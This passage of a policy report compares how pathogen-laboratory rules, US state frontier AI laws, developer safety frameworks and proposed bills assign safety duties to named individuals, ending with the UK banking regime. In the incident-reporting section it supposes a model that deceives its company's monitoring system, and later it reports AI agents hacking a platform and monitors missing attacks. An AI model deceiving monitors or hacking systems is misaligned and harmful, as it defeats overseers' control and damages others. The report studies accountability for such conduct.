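| | United Kingdom | The licence holder must report escapes and near misses | The Pirbright Institute reported its own breaches and HSE prosecuted it |
| Personal penalty | United States | The inspector general can fine any individual who breaks the rules | Organisations paid all ten settlements, while the Army disciplined Dugway's former commander itself |
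| | Canada | A BSO who neglects the job can face prosecution | The government dismissed two scientists, and Parliament reprimanded an official over documents |
| | United Kingdom | Directors and employees can be liable, mainly where people are at risk | The institute was the defendant in the first prosecution under the 2008 order |
| Undiminished duty on the organisation | United States | The laboratory must comply with the whole regulation | Texas A&M paid for failures that the inspector general attributed to its RO |
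| | Canada | The licence holder keeps all its duties | The regulator owned the laboratory at Winnipeg |
| | United Kingdom | The licence conditions bind the licence holder | The council could not prove which laboratory released the virus in 2007 |

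## Whom do frontier AI laws and developers' own rules name today?

American states' frontier AI laws require developers to name few people, if any. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will each require large developers to give the state the names of three contacts, while California doesn't require a named person. New York passed a law that would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but the legislature repealed that wording within months. Some developers have created their own safety posts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest to a laboratory's responsible official, although Anthropic defines the role and can change it.

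### The clause New York repealed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before releasing a frontier model. The protocol had to "Designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance".

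That wording is close to the American RO's duty to ensure compliance, and the designated staff would have been compliance officers. But the role would have had few of the RO's other features. The Act didn't define "senior" or require anyone outside the company to approve the choice. It gave the designated staff no stated powers, and it placed the duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours on the developer, not on them. Several people could have shared the job, so a regulator might still have had to work out which of them was responsible for a particular failure.

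The public might never have learned their names. A developer had to publish its protocol but could redact it to protect employees' privacy. The attorney general could demand a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

The Act's duties bound the developer, so the developer would have paid any penalty, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Act set no penalty for the senior staff.

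### Three contacts instead

Hochul signed the Act on condition that lawmakers amend it in 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

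The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the December text and replaced it with one that mostly copies California's law. California's law has no clause on senior personnel, so New York probably dropped its clause to match California, not because anyone objected to naming people. Cooley also lists an audit requirement and whistleblower protections among the deletions. The text Hochul signed in December contains neither, so the firm may have been describing an earlier draft.

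The repealed clause may have applied for about a week. The December text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, lists 19 March as the date it took effect. The amendment followed eight days later and moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

From then on, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The statement must identify a "point of contact, secondary contact, and tertiary contact". The point of contact "shall be responsible for receiving inquiries" from the state. The Act gives the other two no duties, but presumably they answer inquiries when the first is away.

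All three are contact people in the sense used here. An outside lawyer or a junior member of the policy team could do the job. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed statements but will leave out the contact information, so outsiders won't know whom a company chose.

The disclosure statement resembles a pathogen licence in that a developer can't lawfully operate without it, but the state doesn't approve the contacts. The company pays a specific fine of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue. For more serious failures, such as not reporting an incident or not following its own frontier AI framework, the company can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

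New York could still require more of developers, because a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and may make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to appoint a chief information security officer and have their most senior executive sign an annual statement on compliance. The office could try similar rules for AI. A developer would probably object that the legislature had just repealed a requirement to designate senior staff, and that the power to collect information doesn't include the power to create positions.

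### An incident on a Friday

Suppose that on a Friday morning in 2027, an engineer at a large developer discovers that a model in internal use has been deceiving the company's monitoring system, outside any test designed to provoke this. If the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, it is a critical safety incident under New York law, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has happened. The engineer tells her manager, who thinks it is a software bug, and by Monday afternoon, more than 72 hours after her discovery, nobody has told the state.

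The Act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's, and the select agent regulation has the same gap. The Act also doesn't make any individual responsible for filing the report. The three contacts only have to receive inquiries, and the state can't inquire about an incident it doesn't know about.

Under the December text, the engineer would at least have had someone to tell, because the protocol would have identified senior staff responsible for compliance. Those staff would have had no personal duty to notify the state, but if she had told them, they could hardly have claimed that the report was someone else's job.

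### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, the law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices". The developer doesn't have to say who is in charge of those practices. Its transparency reports must give people a way to contact the company, but a web form would probably be enough. No executive has to sign or certify anything. The company has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

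In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require an annual independent audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

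Illinois requires the same three contacts as New York, but developers must renew their statement every year instead of every two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires an auditor to assess a developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement the law's requirements. As with ROs, outsiders can't easily tell whether such people have real authority, but an auditor who can read unredacted company documents has a better chance of finding out.

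The Illinois law's weakness is that it doesn't expressly require a developer to designate anyone. An auditor who finds no senior person in charge can criticise the developer in the report, but it isn't clear that the developer has broken the law. The pressure would come mainly from publicity, because the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

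The lead auditor must also sign the report to certify its results. This is the only personal certification the three states' laws require, and it comes from an outsider. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The law's fines apply to developers, so an auditor who carelessly certified a bad report would instead risk reputational harm and ordinary negligence claims.

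Illinois also makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance. Staff who manage critical risks must have an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and officers and directors must see those reports at least every quarter, except any that accuse them personally. The law also bars retaliation against these staff for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. A head of safety at an AI developer would therefore have clearer protection than a Canadian biological safety officer (BSO), because the Canadian Act has no section on retaliation. California has similar whistleblower rules, but New York's amended Act has none.

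These state laws may not last. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the White House has called for federal law to override them.

### Executives in the European code

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

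The code's eighth safety commitment requires each signatory to define who oversees systemic risk (the code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is adequate. The signatory must also give those people suitable resources.

The code describes one arrangement that is presumed sufficient. A board committee or other independent body oversees the risks, and executives who run research or product development manage them. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and must not run the business activities that create them. The code describes senior roles in more detail than any American state law. Its executives are compliance officers, since it sets no personal penalties for them, and the company can choose and replace them without the AI Office's approval.

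The table classifies the laws and the code by the four forms of naming. None of them creates a personally liable executive.

| Law or code | Who is named | Form | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Compliance officer | Repealed in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act as amended | Three contacts | Contact person | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
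| California's SB 53 | Nobody | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois's SB 315, disclosure statement | Three contacts | Contact person | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, audit | Any senior personnel whom the developer has designated | Compliance officer | Audits start in 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315, audit report | The lead auditor | Certifier, but not an executive | Audits start in 2028 |
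| EU code of practice | Executives responsible for systemic risk | Compliance officer | Binds companies that sign |

### How many developers have a safety executive?

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company had an executive risk officer, a senior person dedicated to managing risk.

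Scores ranged from 0 per cent, for a framework that didn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary one. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others reviewed the scores. The median score on the executive risk officer criterion was 0 per cent. Anthropic scored 75 per cent, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent each, and the other eight companies scored 0 per cent.

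| Developer | Nearest post or body in its framework | Score for an executive risk officer | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | 75% | Compliance officer |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer, with other senior executives as owners of risks | 25% | Compliance officer |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | 0% | None, as it is a committee |
| Meta | A leadership team | 0% | None |
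| Google DeepMind | Governance reviews by unspecified bodies | 0% | None |
| xAI | A brief account of who owns risks | 0% | None clearly defined |

A zero means only that a company's framework doesn't describe such an executive. The company may still have one, because the researchers deliberately ignored other documents and couldn't observe what happened inside the companies. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall. This calls for some caution about G42's scores but hardly affects the finding that most frameworks don't describe a safety executive.

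The same frameworks scored much higher on procedures for deciding whether to develop or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 per cent. Yet Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. A developer can describe in detail which reports must reach its leaders without giving anyone the power to overrule those leaders.

### Who can stop a release?

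Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has the strongest formal powers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the study scored, lists the officer's duties as including "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions" and ensuring the policy has enough resources. The officer can presumably stop such a decision by refusing to approve it. The chief executive also takes part in these decisions, and the two report them to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

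Anthropic fills the post itself, and in October 2024 it chose Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. No regulator had to approve him, and no frontier AI law would have prevented the company from replacing him. His seniority probably made it easier for him to refuse a release, but he also helped lead the research that produced the models. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. Under the European code, someone who ran research could manage the risks but couldn't be the executive who monitors how they are managed.

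Anthropic replaced the May 2025 policy in February 2026, so the 75 per cent score doesn't apply to its current rules. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. An officer who wants to refuse a release has a weaker case when the company's policy no longer requires a pause.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. It scored 90 per cent as an advisory committee, but it can't stop a release, because the framework that the study scored allows leaders to decide without it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company dealt with safety concerns. Directors might find it easier than an employee would to resist the chief executive, but they can do so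 only if they hear about the problem.

Microsoft's framework gives designated senior executives authority to manage risks, and scored highest of the twelve on that point. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but the framework doesn't clearly define the job, so the title alone doesn't establish a power to block a release. Meta refers to a particular leadership team. Google DeepMind's framework mentions governance reviews without identifying who conducts them. xAI's procedure for release decisions was one of the two vaguest, scoring 10 per cent.

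Unusually, G42's framework lists the members of its Frontier AI Governance Board by job title, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist, who has the same possible conflict as Anthropic's officer.

### When a company rule becomes a legal duty

These posts are voluntary, but state law can make some of them enforceable. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Suppose a published framework requires a safety officer to approve every release, and the chief executive releases a model without asking the officer. The company has arguably broken the law and could be fined up to $1 million, but the chief executive would owe nothing under any of the three laws.

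A company can avoid this in at least two ways. First, the post has to be in the document that counts as the legal framework, and a company can have more than one policy document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its main policy. Second, a company can amend its framework to remove the post, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

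The rule could discourage developers from promising a powerful safety officer, because they can then be fined for ignoring that officer. A promise of only "internal governance practices" is much harder to break. Stelling and colleagues also consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. A law requiring every framework to include the post would remove the advantage of promising less.

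### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these makes a particular executive answerable for safety. The executives signed in person, but signing a promise about the future didn't make them certifying executives.

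The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would name someone to oversee it. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. Clayton works for the government, so his appointment doesn't determine who is in charge of safety at any of the six companies.

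## What personal duties have been proposed for AI executives?

Legislators and campaigners have proposed that AI executives oversee a safety plan, sign a statement about it, or face punishment for serious misconduct. None of the proposals below follows the laboratory model, in which a government vets and approves one official who must then report to it. One federal bill uses the phrase "responsible official", but for someone at an outside verification firm rather than at the developer.

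### California's signed statement

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, required a developer to designate senior personnel to ensure that employees and contractors followed its written safety protocol. New York's repealed clause was very similar. SB 1047 also required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance for California's attorney general.

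The statement had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. It also had to describe how the signing officer had verified compliance, including what material the officer had reviewed. An executive could hardly have completed that part honestly without reading anything.

Drafts of the bill before August 2024 would have required the officer to certify compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury, which in California can bring up to four years in prison. Critics in the industry warned that developers could go to jail for misjudging a model. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He nevertheless removed the perjury clause and the agency that August, while keeping the clause on senior personnel. The final bill had no criminal penalties.

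Wiener was right that an honest mistake would not have been perjury, so the amendment changed less than the debate made it seem, but it removed the only threat of prison for the person who signed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and he did not object to the duties on senior staff. SB 53, the law California passed a year later, contains neither provision.

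### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, would create federal rules for frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes company fines, licensed outside verifiers and emergency orders, but no accountable executive, and the full text doesn't create one either.

Most of the federal proposal's duties apply to "large" developers, which have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. These developers would have to give the Commerce Department the names of three contacts, as in New York and Illinois. The federal fine for a missing or false statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

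A privately held developer would also have to identify everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The government would therefore know who owns the company and who responds to government correspondence, but not who is in charge of safety.

The bill requires an annual audit, which must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement its frontier AI framework. As in Illinois, no provision requires the developer to designate anyone. SB 1047's audit section used almost the same words, but they made more sense there because that bill also required the designation. Later drafters seem to have kept the audit language and dropped the requirement.

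### The verifier's responsible official

"Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety work is good enough and report at least every six months. The verifier's "lead assessment partner or equivalent responsible official" would have to sign each report, certifying that the report is accurate and complete and that the verifier was qualified, had no conflicts of interest, and followed the regulations.

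This arrangement would give an outsider some of the features of a laboratory's Responsible Official (RO). The government would check the verifier's independence and methods before licensing it. However, the licence would belong to the organisation, and the bill does not provide for separate approval of the person who signs. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If an earlier favourable finding stops being valid, the verifier must report that within seven days.

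The verifier has much less authority than an RO should have. It can recommend corrections, and the developer must say within 14 days what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then gives its opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The section on verification doesn't expressly require the developer to make the corrections, though later regulations could make some of them compulsory.

The person who signs for the verifier would also face little risk from lawsuits. Licensed verifiers would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury, and the claimant would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the work, since it could hardly insure itself against a disaster costing billions. Even with immunity, a dishonest verifier could lose its licence, and knowingly lying to a federal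 agency is already a crime.

The outsider must certify what it has learned about the developer's safety work. Nobody at the developer has to sign anything comparable, even the people who know that work best. A developer may not knowingly make false statements in the report it publishes with a new model, but no executive has to vouch for that report.

### Prison for defying an order

The FRONTIER Act would expose executives to personal penalties in one situation. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even one it uses only internally. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation, could be fined up to $1 million per violation and imprisoned for up to ten years.

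A chief executive who received an order to stop a training run and told her team to finish it anyway would have directed a violation. An engineer who knew about the order and kept the run going could also face prison, because the offence applies to any "person", whatever their job. A safety director who heard about the violation and did nothing would face less legal risk, because the clause doesn't mention people who merely let a breach happen, whereas Canada's pathogen law covers directors who acquiesced.

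The bill also sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation for anyone the order binds, with each day counting as a separate violation. The order would bind the company, its affiliates, and people who know about the order and act together with them. An executive could fall into that last group without being the company's named contact or having a formal safety role.

The executive would struggle to argue in her defence that the order was a mistake. The bill bars courts hearing an enforcement action from re-examining whether a final order is valid, so the developer would have to challenge the order separately in the federal district court in Washington. A judge might hesitate to apply that bar to someone facing prison, and the bill preserves constitutional claims.

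These penalties apply only after the Secretary has issued an order. A chief executive who ignored a year of internal warnings before the order would have committed no offence under this section. The penalties support the government's power to stop a model but give executives no personal duty to find out whether stopping it is necessary.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Chris Murphy (Democrat, Connecticut) announced a bill aimed at AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without a person directing every step. The announcement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was unclear whether existing law covered such attacks. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse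 Act, the main federal hacking law, or pass new laws.

That Act mostly requires intentional or knowing conduct. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, points out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

The new bill would make it easier to hold developers liable. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking. The developer would not need to know about any particular attack.

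MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley earlier spoke more narrowly, of charging companies that know their agents are capable of crime. "Reason to know" would also cover a developer with facts from which a reasonable person would have concluded that its agents had this capability, so a company couldn't protect itself by declining to test them. A frontier developer that tests its models for hacking ability and publishes the results could hardly deny knowing about that ability, so most cases against such companies would probably be argued over safeguards.

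The reported terms don't specify which safeguards count, so courts might have to decide case by case. Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* on an October 2026 discussion in Washington about whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment, monitored its agents and reacted quickly enough. Those three precautions seem likely to come up in any trial.

Monitoring would be particularly difficult to judge. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that studies AI companies' models, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents often work too fast for detailed human supervision. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). A jury might have to decide whether a monitor that missed an attack was still a reasonable safeguard.

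The bill would also apply to operators, the people and businesses that run agents. MeriTalk describes the test as knowingly running an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The more natural meaning is that the user is reckless, and Hawley's own account was about users who deploy agents recklessly. Read literally, MeriTalk's wording applies "recklessly" to the software, which would be odd because the law doesn't normally attribute a state of mind to software.

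### Would chief executives go to prison?

In the sponsors' announcement, Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Hawley's statements were mostly about making companies pay and letting prosecutors charge them.

The reported terms are closer to Hawley's version. They make developers and operators liable, but don't mention executives or require a company to name one. Since a company can't go to prison, Murphy's claim is correct only if "developer" includes individuals, or if some other rule makes executives guilty of the company's offence.

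A "developer" could be a person or a company. The existing hacking law punishes "whoever" commits its offences, which includes both, and an amendment might do the same. Dickinson Wright also describes the bill as covering "the people who build AI agents", although that could be loose wording. Even under a broad definition, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular executive counted as a developer. This would be easier to show for a founder who directs the research than for a chief executive who mainly raises money.

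Under the ordinary federal rule, an accomplice must intend to help the crime happen, so an executive who merely had reason to know about an agent's abilities wouldn't qualify. Prosecutors might try the responsible corporate officer doctrine instead, but courts have applied it mainly to food, drug and environmental offences. Murphy predicts prison for executives, but the bill's reported terms wouldn't clearly lead to it.

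Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, illustrates how a bill can create crimes without putting any executive at risk of prison. It would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Hawley, 2026) describes "criminal penalties on companies".

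Keith reported that speakers at the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. They also noted that recklessness is enough for some crimes. The objection about intent is stronger against the rule for developers than the rule for operators, because "reason to know" can describe someone who was careless but never aware of a danger.

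The bill also faces political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Dickinson Wright's guide, dated 9 November, still treats the bill as one that might pass.

### Executives in court without a new law

An executive can become a defendant under existing law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued OpenAI and, personally, its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dickinson Wright, Uthmeier wants to stop the company from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. Altman must answer the case in his own name, though being named doesn't establish that he is liable.

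Forkast describes a Florida proposal to apply the state's law on aiding and abetting crimes to AI, and says this would create liability for those who own, control, distribute or profit from a system. That claim seems too broad, because accomplices generally have to intend the crime, and a shareholder who earns money from a chatbot doesn't usually intend crimes involving it.

### Bills that leave executives out

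Several other federal proposals would hold only the company responsible. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Its supporters could argue that the risk of the company losing a very large lawsuit would make executives careful even without personal duties. That incentive is weaker for executives who expect to leave before such a loss.

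The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most advanced models. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action bipartisan House bill* reproduces a POLITICO report that companies could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The reported duty falls on the company, whereas a laboratory-style law would identify the person who would carry out these measures and a deputy to act in their absence.

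The AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill, would require a foreign developer to designate an agent to accept legal papers before offering an AI system in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A developer without an agent couldn't deploy any AI system there, and the attorney general would publish a register of agents. Unlike New York's contacts, these agents would be publicly identifiable, but they would only be contact people with no safety duties.

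### A British AI officer

In November 2023 Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords. The bill would have led to regulations requiring any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business used AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination. Listed companies would have to name the officer in their annual strategic report.

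"Any business" is so broad that a hairdresser with a booking chatbot would need an officer just as a frontier developer would, and a regulator would struggle to keep track of so many officers. The officer's duty to "ensure" safe use is also as open-ended as the American RO's duty to ensure compliance.

Under the Senior Managers Regime in banking, regulators approve the most senior managers before they start. The bill had no provision for a regulator to vet an AI officer, and it left offences and penalties to later regulations. It fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but a private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's support.

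### Anthony Aguirre's case for personal liability

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes much heavier liability. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He worries most about systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence, because he thinks people wouldn't be able to control them. He therefore argues that the law should treat building or running one as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives.

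The company would then be strictly liable for any harm. If several companies were responsible, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) or wilful misconduct. The worst cases would bring criminal penalties.

Aguirre would apply only ordinary liability rules to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or that their developers can show to be safe and controllable. He wants to give companies a strong reason to build these systems instead of ones that are at once powerful, general and autonomous. An executive could avoid most of the personal risk by choosing to build a system covered by the ordinary rules.

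Aguirre's approach also addresses a weakness in company liability. A company can't pay more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, its shareholders lose no more if the disaster is larger still. Executives may share in the profits from a risky project while losing, at worst, their jobs and their shares, but under Aguirre's approach they could also go to prison.

Personal liability would add very little compensation, since even a billionaire could pay for only part of the damage from a major catastrophe. Its value would have to come from deterrence, which is weaker if an executive thinks the disaster is very unlikely or expects that nobody could prove gross negligence. After the worst outcomes that Aguirre fears, there might be no working court to impose liability.

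Aguirre sets a higher threshold for holding executives liable than the Hawley-Murphy Senate bill sets for developers. Under the bill, a developer with reason to know that its agent could hack might be liable for an ordinary lack of care. If "developer" included executives, the bill could therefore imprison people whose conduct was less blameworthy than Aguirre would require.

### The proposals compared

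| Proposal | Form of naming | Mental state required | Penalty | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, before August 2024 | Compliance officer and certifying executive | A knowing lie, for perjury | Up to four years in prison for perjury | Amended |
| SB 1047, final text | Compliance officer and certifying executive | No personal crime | Civil penalties | Vetoed in September 2024 |
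| FRONTIER Act, disclosure statement | Contact person | None | $10,000 a day for the company | Proposed in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier's report | Certifier outside the developer | Wilful misconduct, for lawsuits over death or serious injury | Damages, or loss of the verifier's licence | Proposed in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Personal liability without a named post | Wilfulness, for the crime | Up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation | Proposed in July 2026 |
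| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | No named post | Knew or had reason to know of hacking capabilities | Criminal and civil liability, with prison for executives uncertain | Announced in October 2026, not passed by 9 November |
| AI LEAD Act | Contact person for foreign developers | None | No deployment in the United States | Proposed |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Compliance officer | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Reintroduced in March 2025 |
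| Aguirre's proposal | Personally liable executive | Gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Personal liability, with criminal penalties in the worst cases | Essay, not a bill |

Even without an amendment, the FRONTIER Act could still lead to a named executive. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, which must cover internal governance. The Under Secretary could try to require every framework to name a senior person with authority to stop a release. A company that ignored its own framework could owe up to $1 million a day. Developers would probably object, as they might in New York, that lawmakers had chosen not to require senior personnel.

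A state might also try to regulate who must be in charge of safety. The bill would override new state rules on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state could argue that its rule falls outside these categories, though a duty to tell the state that person's name might count as disclosure. Government vetting would be a bigger step for federal officials, because the bill doesn't expressly empower the Under Secretary to approve or reject a developer's staff.

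## Has naming individuals changed conduct in finance and other industries?

Naming individuals has made some senior people more careful about what they sign and who is in charge of what. The evidence that it has prevented misconduct or disasters is much weaker, mainly because governments usually introduced it alongside several other reforms. Researchers have written most about the UK's regime for senior bankers and the American requirement that executives certify company accounts. An older American doctrine allows courts to convict executives who knew nothing of a violation, but prosecutors seldom use it.

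### How the UK Senior Managers Regime works

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) quotes this line in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

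The UK's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. A person needs a regulator's approval before taking a senior post, such as chief executive, head of finance or chair of the risk committee. In the year to September 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It interviewed about 5 per cent of candidates and had never formally rejected one. Some firms probably withdrew applications after the PRA signalled that it would refuse them, so the check may be stricter than these figures suggest, but outsiders can't tell.

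Each senior manager also has a statement of responsibilities, which lists what that person is in charge of. Regulators require a bank to assign certain responsibilities, such as outsourcing and whistleblowing, to somebody. The bank also keeps a map of how all the responsibilities fit together. After a failure, the regulator can use these documents to look up who was in charge.

IFLR's *PRIMER* explains that regulators can act against a senior manager if the manager's area broke a rule and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it, so being in charge isn't enough for liability.

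The commission had wanted a harsher rule that, according to the economist John Kay, would have held executives liable for wrongdoing in their area even without specific knowledge of it. In *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability*, Kay (2015) accused the government of retreating. Parliament had first legislated to presume senior managers responsible unless they proved they had taken reasonable steps. The government dropped that reversed burden of proof before it took effect. A lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* welcomed the change. The regulator now has to prove that a manager's steps were inadequate.

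Parliament did keep a new crime of making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison. The same lawyer thought people would see it largely as a political move. No conviction is publicly known.

### The fine on TSB's technology chief

Carlos Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB had been renting its computer systems from its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted TSB to move to a platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run.

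TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. Some problems lasted for months.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) begins its case against Abarca with his duties. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of designing and managing the migration, and he was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register listed him as owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank. With all these duties, he could hardly argue that someone else had been in charge.

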